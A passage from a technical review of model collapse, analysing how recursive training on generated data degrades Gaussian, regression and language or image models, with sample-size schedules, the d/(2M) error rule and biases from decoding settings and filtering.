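Suresh and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the standard deviation falls to zero at roughly M generations. That is the right order of magnitude, but the median standard deviation is still 61% of σ after M generations and takes about 4.6M generations to fall to a tenth of σ. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time in these simple models when each generation has many samples and the estimator is close to maximum likelihood. With a million samples per generation, it would take about 13 million generations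 for 95% of runs to lose nine-tenths of their standard deviation.

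## How fast the samples must grow to stop collapse

Shumailov and colleagues state Theorem 3.1 only for a fixed sample size, so it doesn't cover a loop whose datasets keep growing. In such a loop, each new fit is more precise than the last, so the steps of the random walk get shorter. They shorten fast enough to stop collapse only if the sum of the reciprocals of the sample sizes stays finite.

### One condition for both kinds of collapse

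With the unbiased estimator, the variance of the fitted mean is σ² S_n, where S_n = 1/M_0 + 1/M_1 + … + 1/M_{n−1}. The error in the mean therefore stays finite over infinitely many generations if and only if S_n has a finite limit.

The fitted variance depends on the same sum. After n generations, the random walk of its logarithm has drifted by about −S_n, with random fluctuations of typical size √(2S_n). If S_n has a finite limit, both stay finite, and the fitted variance settles at some value above zero. If S_n grows without limit, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, as it does with a constant sample size. In either case, the median fitted variance is roughly σ² e^(−S_n).

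So the condition for avoiding collapse is that

Σ 1/M_i is finite.

Whether Σ 1/M_i is finite also determines whether variety survives under maximum likelihood. The expected fitted variance is σ² multiplied by (1 − 1/M_i) for every generation, and this product stays above zero exactly when the sum is finite. The error in the mean stays bounded whatever the sample sizes, so the only risk is that the width shrinks to zero.

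### Four schedules

The table gives S_n, the variance of the fitted mean in units of σ², for chains that each start from 1,000 real examples. It includes the power schedule twice, with exponents of 1.1 and 2.

| Schedule | M_i | After 10 generations | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 | In the limit | Size of the 1,000th dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,000 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 1,000 | Infinite | 1,000 |
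| Linear | 1,000(i + 1) | 0.0029 | 0.0075 | 0.014 | Infinite | 1 million |
| Power 1.1 | 1,000(i + 1)^1.1 | 0.0027 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 0.011 | 2 million |
| Power 2 | 1,000(i + 1)² | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 1 billion |
| Doubling | 1,000 × 2^i | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | about 5 × 10^303 |

Linear growth fails the condition, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so collapse is still certain eventually. But the sum grows only logarithmically, which makes collapse too slow to matter in practice. After a million generations, the error in the mean is typically 0.12σ, and the median run has lost 1.4% of its variance. Losing half would take more than 10^300 generations.

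An exponent of 1.1 is enough to make the sum finite, but the difference from linear growth takes many generations to matter. The chain with linear growth needs about 22,000 generations to accumulate as much error as the chain with exponent 1.1 accumulates over infinitely many generations.

Doubling the sample size each round gives a total of 2σ²/M, where M is the number of real examples. Xu and colleagues use this case to show that an endless chain of purely generated data need not diverge. Half of the total comes from the single fit to real data, and the other half from all later generations combined. Quadratic growth does slightly better than doubling, even though its datasets are far smaller in later rounds. Most of the total comes from the early rounds, and quadratic growth uses more samples in the second, third and fourth rounds (4,000, 9,000 and 16,000 instead of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000).

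### Any power above one is enough

The supplement to the *Nature* article twice gives the requirement as superlinear growth, "perhaps quadratically". Quadratic growth is unnecessary for unbiased estimates, since any power of i above 1 is enough. But superlinear growth is not always enough. If M_i grows like i ln i, the sum of 1/M_i still diverges, although only like ln ln i. Growth like i (ln i)² is enough, even though it is slower than any power above 1. Shumailov and colleagues are right that even when the sum converges, the expected distance stays above zero unless every sample is infinite.

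Xu and colleagues tried an exponent of 1.1 on three one-parameter models (the scale of a gamma distribution, the rate of an exponential and the mean of a normal), starting from 100 real samples and running for 2,000 generations. The mean squared errors kept climbing when the sample size stayed constant, but Xu and colleagues report that the errors stabilised when it grew. By the exact formula, the squared error for the normal mean is 0.069 at the end of the simulation and 0.116 in the limit, so the error had reached only about 60% of its limit and was still rising, too slowly to notice on a plot.

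Another experiment ran 25 rounds on housing data from the 1990 US census, using a model that fits each column's distribution and the correlations between columns. All the quality measures got worse with a constant 1,000 samples per round, but levelled off with the growing 1.1 schedule. This roughly matches the sum of 1/M_i, which predicts that after 25 rounds the squared error of a parameter should be about 25 times that of a single fit under the constant schedule, and 4.3 times under the growing one.

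### Biased fits need faster growth

Quadratic growth is the threshold for a walk whose steps all point the same way. A typical step has length σ/√M_i. In a random walk the squared lengths add up, so the expected squared distance is proportional to Σ 1/M_i. If the steps are aligned, the lengths add up instead, and the distance is proportional to Σ 1/√M_i, which is finite only if M_i grows faster than i².

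Xu and colleagues construct such a case by adding 1/√M to every fitted mean, in a loop where σ = 1. Exactly quadratic growth in the sample size still fails with this estimator, because the accumulated bias never stops growing. Starting from 1,000 real examples, the bias is about 0.24 after 1,000 generations and 0.46 after a million, whereas the random part of the error levels off at 0.04. If the sample size grows with an exponent of 1.1, which was sufficient for the unbiased mean, the bias reaches 1.5 after 1,000 generations.

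Their general theorem covers any bias that falls like M^(−ρ) as the sample grows. A larger ρ means a bias that disappears faster. For M_i growing like a power of i:

- if ρ is at least 1, any power above 1 prevents collapse;
- if ρ is below 1, the power must exceed 1/ρ, and with a smaller power the chain collapses with probability 1.

This is because the total bias is again a sum, Σ M_i^(−ρ), which for M_i = i^a is finite only when aρ is greater than 1. The power a must therefore be above 4/3 when ρ = 3/4, and above 2 when ρ = 1/2. If an estimator's overall error shrinks like 1/√M, its bias must shrink at least that fast, so ρ is at least 1/2 and any power above 2 keeps the total bias finite.

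Maximum likelihood estimators usually fall in the mild case, where the samples need to grow no faster than they do for unbiased estimators. The maximum likelihood estimator of the Gaussian variance has bias −σ²/M, and Xu and colleagues give the rate of an exponential distribution as another example with ρ = 1.

If the bias does not shrink as the samples grow, and keeps pushing in the same direction, no schedule of sample sizes stops collapse. A push of 0.01σ per generation moves the mean by σ in 100 generations, whether each generation has a thousand samples or a trillion. The theorem's assumption fixes only the size of the bias, and a bias that always pointed back towards the truth would hold the chain in place. Some sources of fixed bias in language models are well known, such as sampling settings that favour likely words.

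Extra noise in training causes a similar problem even when it averages zero. In the supplement, Shumailov and colleagues analyze a more general version of the loop that adds such noise to each fitted mean, uncorrelated with the sampling error. Each generation adds the expected square of this noise to the lower bound on the total error. More samples reduce this contribution only to the extent that they also make training more exact.

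Increasing the sample size did not prevent collapse in a language model trained on medical text. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, on radiology reports for four generations beyond the first. Each new model started from the same pretrained weights and was trained only on reports generated by its predecessor. One chain used 5,000 reports per generation, and another increased the number to 25,000 by the fourth. Vocabulary fell from 6,025 words to 62 in the first chain and 84 in the second. Perplexity on real reports, which measures how badly a model predicts them, rose 39-fold with fixed samples and 64-fold with growing ones.

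He and colleagues conclude that growth made matters worse, and blame systematic bias that extra data reinforces. It is doubtful that growth made matters worse, because the growing chain's perplexity of 346.6 is well within the noise of the fixed-size result, which was 211.5 with a spread of ±209. But growth clearly failed to prevent the damage. Four rounds of 5,000 samples give S_n = 0.0008, which is far too small for a random walk to move a parameter that all the reports help to estimate. Most of the damage must have come from something other than this kind of sampling error, either bias or the loss of words that appear in only a handful of reports.

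### Later models rarely beat the first

Increasing the sample size can at best preserve the information in the first fit, because generated samples carry no new information about the true mean. Even if every later sample were infinitely large, the variance of the final mean would not fall below σ²/M_0, the variance from the first fit to real data.

A later model can still be better than the first by chance. Xu and colleagues calculate the probability of this for a loop that fits only the mean. Suppose the first fit is too high. The later rounds add a random displacement that is independent of this error. The final model is closer to the truth only if the displacement is downward and less than twice the first error. Half of all displacements are upward and some of the downward ones are too large, so the probability is always below one half.

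For a single mean their formula reduces to

P = 1/2 − arctan(√v/2)/π

where v is the variance added by the later rounds divided by the variance of the first fit. One extra generation of the same size has v = 1 and gives a 35% chance of improvement. Nine extra generations give 19%. Under doubling, v never exceeds 1, so the chance stays at about 35% however long the chain runs. The number of real examples cancels out, which Xu and colleagues confirmed by simulating a million ten-step chains for each of several starting sizes.

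The chance falls quickly as the number of parameters grows, because a random displacement in many dimensions rarely points back at the target. With v = 1, it is about 7% for ten means and roughly one in a million for a hundred. These figures apply to a closed loop, whereas a person or program that checks the generated samples and discards bad ones adds information that the first fit did not have.

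### Do real training sets grow fast enough?

Any constant growth factor above 1 satisfies the condition. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that language-model datasets have grown by a factor of 3.7 per year. If one generation lasted a year and growth continued at that rate forever, S_n would approach 1.37/M_0, so the generated rounds together would add 37% to the squared error of the first fit. With two generations a year, they would add 108%.

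The trend cannot go on forever with text from the web. Epoch AI estimates that the largest public datasets are about ten times the size of those now in use, and at 3.7 times a year a tenfold increase takes less than two years. Some recent models already show slower growth. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion for its successor, released about eighteen months later, whereas the trend would have predicted a sevenfold increase. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an existing model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion further tokens, roughly as many as it was first trained on. A chain that continued with rounds of equal size would fail the condition.

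It would hardly matter, though, because a thousand equal rounds of 15 trillion samples give S_n of about 7 × 10^(−11). The condition describes what happens after infinitely many generations, so we can't tell from any finite history of dataset sizes whether it holds. In practice, it is more useful to calculate S_n over the planned generations. For quantities that depend on the whole dataset, S_n is negligible on any of these schedules.

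Token counts are also only a rough stand-in for M. Our World in Data (2026) explains that Epoch AI's figures count each data point once, however often a model sees it in training. That suits this analysis, because repeating a sample does not reduce its sampling error. But neighbouring tokens in a document depend on one another, so a trillion tokens are equivalent to far fewer than a trillion independent draws. Most of these tokens also did not come from the previous model. DeepSeek-V4's developers filtered batches of automatically generated text out of their web data, citing the risk of model collapse.

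### What the growth costs

In a closed loop, the supply of generated data is limited only by computing power. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling the data in each generation also doubles the training compute, even if the model never gets larger. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. That growth would allow slightly more than two doublings of the data a year if models stayed the same size.

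Power schedules require far less data, because the percentage increase from one dataset to the next keeps shrinking. With an exponent of 1.1, the eleventh dataset is 11% larger than the tenth, and the 101st is 1.1% larger than the hundredth.

If the number of generations is known in advance, dividing a fixed total of generated samples equally among the rounds adds less variance than growing the rounds, because equal sizes minimize Σ 1/M_i. In a chain of ten fits that starts from 1,000 real examples, doubling the sample size each round uses 1,022,000 generated samples over the nine rounds after the first and adds 0.0010σ² to the variance of the mean. Nine equal rounds of about 113,600 samples use the same total and add 0.00008σ², about a thirteenth as much.

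## From one bell curve to a model with many parameters

Sampling error hardly moves a parameter estimated from the whole dataset, even over a thousand generations of 15 trillion samples each. But a large language model has billions of parameters, and all of them undergo random walks at once. Their errors add up, so the total error depends on the number of training samples per parameter.

### The error per parameter

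Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts errors in different parameters on one scale. For a true distribution p and a model q, it is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over data x drawn from p. It is zero if p and q are identical, and its unit is the nat. A model that gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads has a KL error of 0.02 nats per toss. For a language model, the KL error per token is its cross-entropy loss on real text minus the lowest loss any model could reach. An error of 0.1 nats per token raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

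Suppose someone fits a model with d parameters to M independent samples by maximum likelihood. If the model can represent the true distribution and M is large, the expected KL error is about

d/(2M)

Near the true parameters, the KL error grows with the square of the distance from them. In suitable coordinates, a parameter error of size e produces a KL error of e²/2 nats, whatever its direction. In the same coordinates, maximum likelihood estimates every parameter with variance 1/M, because the data determine a parameter more precisely when it affects the distribution more strongly. Each parameter therefore adds 1/(2M) nats to the expected KL error, and d parameters add d/(2M).

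The next generation starts from the fitted parameters and adds a fresh error of the same size. Each parameter is a random walk whose variance grows by 1/M per generation, which gives

expected KL error after n generations ≈ nd/(2M)

If the sample sizes vary, n/M becomes the familiar sum Σ 1/M_i.

A single Gaussian has two parameters, so the rule gives n/M, and in this case one can check it for any number of generations. The check uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the model's output instead of the real data:

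½ [σ_n²/σ² + (μ_n − μ)²/σ² − 1 − ln(σ_n²/σ²)]

With the unbiased estimator, the first term averages 1, the second averages n/M, and the logarithm averages about −n/(M − 1), so the total is very nearly n/M. With maximum likelihood, the first two terms together average exactly 1 and the logarithm averages about −2n/M, so the total is again n/M. This total grows linearly for as long as the loop runs. The KL error measured on real data grows at the same rate at first, but rises faster once n is comparable to M, because a model that has become too narrow gives real data extremely low probabilities.

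A Gaussian in 100 dimensions has 5,150 parameters (100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances), while a single bell curve has two. With 10,000 samples per generation, each refit adds about 0.26 nats of error to the 100-dimensional Gaussian, compared with 0.0001 for the single bell curve.

### What the rule requires

The rule is a standard result in statistics. *Asymptotic Expansion of Risk for a Regression Model with respect to α-Divergence* (Sheena, 2017) gives d/(2M) as the leading term for a family of distance measures, including KL divergence in both directions. The corrections are of order 1/M², so they matter little when M is large, but their size depends on the model.

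For a list of K word frequencies, d is K − 1 because the frequencies must sum to 1. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) proves that 2M times the KL error approaches a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so the relative differences between runs shrink as d grows, and would be below 0.01% with a billion parameters. The average error is therefore a good estimate of the error in nearly every run of a model with very many well-estimated parameters, though it is a poor one for a particular run of a single bell curve. However, the proof keeps the list fixed while M grows. A finite sample may miss a rare word, and the fitted model then gives that word probability zero, which makes the KL error on real data infinite.

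If the model cannot represent the true distribution, the error has an additional term. *Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood* (2008) splits the expected KL error into a misspecification part, which no amount of data removes, and a sampling part, which equals d/(2M) only if the model is correct. When fitting and resampling are repeated, the misspecification part arises mainly at the first fit, for example when a bell curve is fitted to data with two humps.

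Barzilai and Shamir prove that some further regularity is necessary, because models can collapse even when maximum likelihood approaches the truth as samples increase. They construct cases where this collapse is arbitrarily quick, with the original data still in the training set. So the rule is safe for textbook models, but we can't assume it holds for a neural network just because the network learns well from real data.

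Xu and colleagues extend part of their random-walk analysis to any estimator whose errors become Gaussian in large samples. Their formula for the chance that a later model beats the first is exact for Gaussian means, and for these other estimators it holds in the limit of large samples. They tested it on exponential distributions and logistic regression, simulating a million ten-step chains per setting. In logistic regression, the simulated chance moved towards the formula's value as the starting sample grew from 100 to 400. The theorem fixes the number of generations before letting M grow, so it covers short chains with large samples, which is also the relevant case for large models.

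Shumailov and colleagues prove a lower bound that does not need a Gaussian model at all. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions is at least the squared distance between their means. If every fitted mean and covariance is right on average, and any extra training noise is uncorrelated with the sampling error, then

expected squared distance ≥ Tr(Σ) × (1/M_0 + 1/M_1 + … + 1/M_{n−1})

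where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates of the data. For 100 coordinates with variance σ² each and constant M, the bound is 100σ² n/M. A second version allows noise that is correlated with the sampling error, provided it is no larger than a constant divided by M, and the bound then falls by terms of order M^(−3/2). The bound is very general, but it counts only errors in the mean, so it misses most of what a model with many parameters can get wrong.

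### Regression confirms the straight line

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, work out a loop in which the number of parameters can be as large as the sample. Their model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each generation draws new inputs from the true distribution, labels them with the previous model's predictions plus random noise of variance σ², and fits new weights by least squares. Only the labels degrade. Each generation adds

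σ² × (d/M) / (1 − d/M)

to the squared test error. Dividing by 2σ² converts this to nats, and when M is much larger than d the result is d/(2M).

| Samples per parameter | d/(2M), nats per generation | Regression formula, nats per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 5.0 |

The error grows linearly in n in every row, but the simple rule greatly underestimates it as M approaches d. If the true signal has ten times the variance of the noise, then after about 190 generations a chain with 20 samples per parameter does worse than a model that always predicts zero. A larger final training set reduces the error of the last fit but not the error inherited from earlier generations, so the test error levels off above zero.

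Dohmatob and colleagues also ran the loop with small two-layer neural networks. When they froze the first layer and trained only the second, the error rose linearly with the number of generations, as in the regression. When they trained both layers, the error rose almost as fast as the square of that number, and their formula gives only a lower bound.

### A claim of quadratic growth

A stronger claim comes from Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong. Guo states that the damage to a Gaussian under replace grows with the square of the number of generations, however large the samples are. The thesis measures damage by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, which lies between 0 and 1. In one dimension the theorem reads

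expected total variation ≥ 1 − e^(−n²/(128πM))

The exact one-dimensional result contradicts this. After n generations of M samples each, the expected reverse KL divergence is n/M, so by Pinsker's inequality the expected total variation is at most √(n/(2M)). With a million samples per generation, this upper bound is 0.10 after 20,000 generations, whereas Guo's theorem gives a minimum of 0.63. The theorem's minimum exceeds the upper bound after about 4,400 generations, so the theorem is false as stated.

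The quadratic term comes from a mistake in the proof. Guo expands the squared displacement of the mean into products of pairs of steps and assigns a positive average to products of different steps. But a later step averages zero whatever happened before it, so these products average zero too. Only the squares of the n steps remain, and their sum is linear in n, as Guo correctly states earlier in the proof. Guo also changes a factor of 1/M² to 1/M, which makes the supposed quadratic term far larger, and derives a lower bound on total variation from inequalities that give only upper bounds.

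Guo also reports an experiment in which the language model Llama-2 7B was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own output in place of the instruction dataset Alpaca, and KL divergence rose as about 0.014n². The measurement may be right even though the theorem is false, but sampling error alone cannot explain it. Steps that all point the same way could, because the displacement then grows like n and the KL error like n². The same may have happened in the two-layer networks of Dohmatob and colleagues. Quadratic growth in an experiment is a reason to look for a bias that recurs in every generation.

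### Tokens per parameter

A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If the d/(2M) rule applied, each generation would add 1/40, or 0.025, nats per token. Ten generations would add 0.25 nats and raise perplexity by 28%. Each parameter would move very little. With a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the variance of each one would grow by only 5 × 10^(−11) per generation in the units used above, but these small changes add up to 0.025 nats across all the parameters.

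DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 22 tokens per parameter, which gives 0.023 nats per generation. It uses only 37 billion of those parameters for any one token, but all of them still count in the rule. A part of the network that handles a tenth of the tokens has a tenth as much data to learn from, so its error on those tokens is ten times larger, but it affects only a tenth of the output, and the two factors cancel. Developers of smaller models often use far more data per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, for which the rule gives 0.00027 nats per generation. Ten generations would raise perplexity by less than 0.3%.

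The condition for avoiding collapse also depends on this ratio. For a fixed model, growing the data by any fixed percentage per generation keeps the total error finite. But if developers enlarge the model in proportion to the data, d/M stays constant and every generation adds the same 0.025 nats, however fast the datasets grow. When model size changes, avoiding collapse requires Σ d_i/M_i to stay finite, where d_i is the number of parameters fitted to the M_i samples in generation i.

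These figures are useful for comparing ratios, but they are not forecasts. The rule implies that the error from limited data falls like 1/M, but for language models the Chinchilla fits show this part of the loss falling much more slowly, roughly as M^−0.3. Dohmatob and colleagues find that regression error falls similarly slowly when the inputs have a long tail of directions with ever smaller variance. In such cases models keep learning weaker patterns as the data grow, and there is no fixed d that the data have fully determined.

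### Which samples and which parameters count

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it already accounts for much of the dependence between tokens in a document. The formula for independent samples can therefore still apply. If whole documents are independent and the model captures the dependence within them, calculating the error per document from the number of documents and dividing by document length gives the same error per token as counting tokens directly. Counting tokens overstates the amount of data when documents are near-copies of each other, or when a developer generates a thousand answers to the same prompt, since those answers give the next model little information about anything else. It also overstates the precision of any single parameter that depends only on differences between documents, such as the share of text on a given topic, because that precision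 depends on the number of documents.

The parameter count is a bigger problem, because the data determine some directions in a network's parameters precisely and others hardly at all. Dohmatob and colleagues handle this in regression with an effective dimension. If λ_k is the variance of the inputs in direction k, and the final model uses a penalty of strength κ on large weights, the effective dimension is

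Σ (λ_k / (λ_k + κ))²

A direction with variance far above κ adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension, and one with variance far below κ adds nearly 0. For example, 300 directions whose variances fall as 1/k² have an effective dimension of about 7 when κ = 0.01. With 600 samples per generation and a final model trained on plenty of data, each earlier generation then adds about a fortieth as much error to the final model as it would without the penalty. However, the penalty also introduces bias, because it suppresses real but weak effects.

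Using the full parameter count as d in d/(2M) gives an absurd result for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Many collapse experiments fine-tune small models, including the study of OPT-125m by Shumailov and colleagues. With 125 million parameters and 2.5 million tokens, the rule gives 25 nats per token in a single generation, while a model that picks uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. If the data effectively determined a million directions, the rule would give 0.2 nats, and with 10,000 directions it would give 0.002. Without an estimate of the effective dimension, the rule cannot give even a rough prediction for such an experiment.

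### Pretrained weights as an anchor

When there are fewer samples than parameters, many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, and which one training reaches depends partly on the starting point. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution closest to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues show that when each generation does this with new inputs and noiseless labels, each fit keeps, on average, a fraction M/d of the squared length of the weights, where M is the number of samples and d is the number of parameters. With 150 samples and 300 parameters, half is left after one generation and about a thousandth after ten. The model moves back toward zero, its starting point, even though the labels contain no noise. If every generation reuses the same inputs, the loss occurs only once.

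Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, add label noise to this loop and prove that the original signal still fades over the generations. They then study how this affects which variables are kept for a later model. On a gene-expression dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 predictors, the variables selected using repeatedly generated labels drifted away from those selected using real labels. Refitting with real labels afterwards did not fix this, because the relevant variables had already been excluded.

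In fine-tuning, the starting point is a pretrained model instead of zero. If every generation restarts from the same pretrained weights, they pull the chain back each time. The Gaussian mean shows how. Let a be the pretrained value, and suppose that training moves the mean a fraction λ of the way from a to the average of the new sample. With known variance σ²,

average distance from a after n generations = λ^n × (μ − a)

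variance of the fitted mean = (σ²/M) × (λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2n))

For λ below 1 the second sum has a limit, so the fitted mean no longer wanders without bound.

| λ | Share of the gap between a and the truth still closed after 10 generations | Variance after 10 generations, in units of σ²/M | Variance in the limit, in units of σ²/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no anchor) | 100% | 10 | Infinite |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.0 | 49 |
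| 0.9 | 35% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The anchor limits the random error, but the model also gradually loses what it learned from the real fine-tuning data, until only the pretrained value remains. An anchor on the variance has a similar effect, pulling a model that has become too narrow back towards the pretrained width. None of this applies if each generation continues from its predecessor's weights. Each step is then scaled down by the factor λ, but the variance of the random error still grows linearly, as λ²σ² n/M, because the starting point moves with the chain.

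In a real network, λ varies across directions in parameter space. If it were the same in all of them, fine-tuning 125 million parameters on 2.5 million tokens of real text would close only about 2% of the gap to the truth. Fine-tuning works because the data determine some directions strongly. In those directions, λ is close to 1 and the random walk is almost free, while in the others the weights stay near their pretrained values. The effective dimension of a fine-tuning loop is roughly the number of free directions.

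An anchored chain with no other source of error should end up close to the pretrained model and keep its wide vocabulary. The GPT-2 models that He and colleagues trained on radiology reports had this anchor, but they still lost nearly all their vocabulary within four generations. The way each model generated its reports, or the way the next model learned from them, must have narrowed the text each time.

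## When sampling settings and filtering push every generation the same way

Sampling error is too weak to remove nearly all of GPT-2's vocabulary in four generations, but an error that repeats in every generation can do damage that fast. Suppose each refit moves the mean of the bell curve by a fixed amount b, on top of the usual random step. After n generations the fixed part adds up to nb, so

expected squared error of the mean = n²b² + nσ²/M

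The bias term overtakes the random term after σ²/(Mb²) generations, which is ten generations for b = 0.01σ and M = 1,000. Larger samples shrink only the random term, so the bias overtakes it sooner. With a million samples, the random step is 0.001σ, and the bias is ten times larger from the first generation.

In a real training loop, much of the bias comes from the sampling settings developers use and the filters they apply to the output. Both usually change the width of the distribution as well as its centre.

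### Three distortions of a bell curve

With unlimited samples every fit is exact and the random walk disappears, which leaves only the effect of the distortion.

Sampling at temperature T means raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. When T is below 1, likely outputs become more likely and unlikely ones rarer. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the variance by T. At T = 0.9, each generation keeps 90% of the previous generation's variance, so 35% of the original variance remains after ten generations. The logarithm of the variance falls by 0.105 per generation, whereas sampling error with a million samples lowers it by about 0.000001.

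Truncation discards the least likely outputs. Keeping the central 95% of a Gaussian cuts both tails at 1.96σ. The discarded 5% contribute 28% of the variance because they lie far from the mean, and the remaining data have a variance of about 0.76σ². The next Gaussian fitted to these data has new, shorter tails, which the next round cuts off, so only 6% of the original variance is left after ten generations. A model flexible enough to learn the cut edges exactly would lose less variance, because refitting would not add new tails. After ten rounds, it would keep the central 60% of the original curve and 21% of the variance.

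Now suppose that some score rises with x, and each generation trains only on the top half of its predecessor's output. The first selection raises the mean by √(2/π)σ, or 0.8σ. But the selected half has only 36% of the variance, so the second selection works on a standard deviation of 0.60σ and gains 0.48σ, and the third gains 0.29σ. The gains form a geometric series with the total

0.798σ / (1 − 0.603) ≈ 2.0σ

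The final model always produces what the first one would have matched or beaten about once in 45 draws.

| Each generation | Share of variance kept per generation | Variance left after ten | Shift of the mean after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples at temperature 0.9 | 90% | 35% | None |
| Keeps the central 95% | 76% | 6% | None |
| Keeps the top half by score | 36% | 0.004% | 2.0σ |

The 2σ ceiling also depends on refitting a symmetric bell curve, which discards the long upper tail of the selected half. After ten rounds, a model that learned the exact shape of each selected half would produce the top 1/1,024 of the original curve, with a mean of 3.4σ. A developer could get the same output by sampling from the first model and keeping the top 1/1,024 of the samples.

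### Decoding settings in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and decoding settings determine how one is chosen. Xie and Hu warn that a low temperature or a tight cutoff removes rare events from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set. How much is removed depends on the setting.

The effect of temperature compounds with each generation. If each model learns its training text exactly, ten generations at a temperature of 0.9 have the same effect on next-token choices as sampling the first model at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If one word has a probability of 90% at some position and another has 10%, the second falls to 8.0% after one generation and to 0.18% after ten.

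In the units of the d/(2M) rule, this bias amounts to 0.0025 nats after one generation and 0.31 after ten. Random error at 20 tokens per parameter would add 0.025 nats per generation if the rule applied, so at this position the bias does not exceed the accumulated random error until the ninth generation. With nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, as for the smaller Llama 3, the bias is larger from the first generation.

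Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Repeating this with the same k removes nothing more, so in this idealised loop all the damage occurs in the first round. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, each round removes the least likely token if its probability is 5% or less. This continues until every remaining token is above 5%, which leaves at most 19 possible continuations at any point in a text. Real networks never learn a probability of exactly zero, so each refit restores a little of the tail, as it does for the bell curve.

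Beam search has a stronger effect because it looks for the single most probable text, building several candidates in parallel and keeping those with the highest total probability. The most probable text can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although real sequences contain about 40 tails. A model trained on that output would learn in one generation that tails never occur. For a Gaussian, the most probable value is the mean, so generating only that value reduces the variance to zero in one generation. Shumailov and colleagues used a five-way beam search to generate the text for their OPT-125m experiment, so its results combine this bias with sampling error.

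### Quality-biased sampling in image models

Image generators have similar settings, which developers use because outputs near the centre of the distribution tend to look better. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes them all with a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where 1 means unbiased sampling. In its Gaussian version, each generation draws from a Gaussian with variance λσ_n² instead of σ_n², which is the temperature case with T = λ.

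With finite samples, this bias has a useful side effect. The steps of the mean shrink along with the variance, and under the unbiased estimator the variance of the fitted mean can never exceed

σ² / (M(1 − λ))

For λ = 0.9 and M = 100, the typical error in the mean stays below 0.32σ however long the loop runs, whereas at λ = 1 it grows without limit. However, the width vanishes much sooner at λ = 0.9. Biased sampling therefore prevents collapse if collapse is defined as growing error, but speeds it up if collapse is defined as vanishing variance.

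Alemohammad and colleagues found the same trade-off in real generators under replace. They trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits, and measured precision (how many generated images look realistic) and recall (how much of the variety in the real images the generator covers). Without sampling bias, both fell. With λ at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose but recall fell faster than it did without the bias. In a longer run, the unbiased digits were illegible by the tenth generation, while digits sampled with λ = 0.8 stayed legible but converged towards a single version of each numeral.

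"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" attributes the decline at λ = 1 to finite samples, as in the Gaussian loop. That explanation is doubtful for the faces, because the first model was trained on 70,000 photographs and the most visible damage was a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger every generation. The paper suggests that the pattern may come from the network's architecture. If so, it is a recurring bias that unbiased sampling cannot remove.

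Fitting can also add a bias, as maximum likelihood does in the Gaussian loop. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that a method for removing such bias from deep generative models slows the loss of diversity.

### Noise that diffusion models leave behind

Some biases make the output noisier instead of more uniform. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. Developers usually stop just before the noise reaches zero, because the network's estimates become unstable there. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, show that this early stopping alone makes a chain of models drift, even if every network is perfect and has unlimited data.

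Let t be the stopping time, so that a larger t leaves more noise. One generation then changes the mean μ_n and variance σ_n² of a Gaussian as follows:

μ_{n+1} = e^(−t/2) μ_n

σ_{n+1}² = e^(−t) σ_n² + 1 − e^(−t)

Repeating this moves the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, so the distribution ends as the pure noise that diffusion models start from. A variance that begins below 1 grows along the way, so variance is a poor measure of the damage, which is the loss of structure.

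Their full model mixes a share α of new real data into every generation, and the chain then settles before it reaches pure noise. The limit is a blend of copies of the original distribution, each more heavily smoothed than the last. To measure what is missing, Khelifa and colleagues split a distribution into components of increasing degree k. Low degrees describe the mean and variance, while high degrees describe finer features such as tails and separate humps. In the limit, the share of a component that survives is

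α e^(−kt/2) / (1 − (1 − α) e^(−kt/2))

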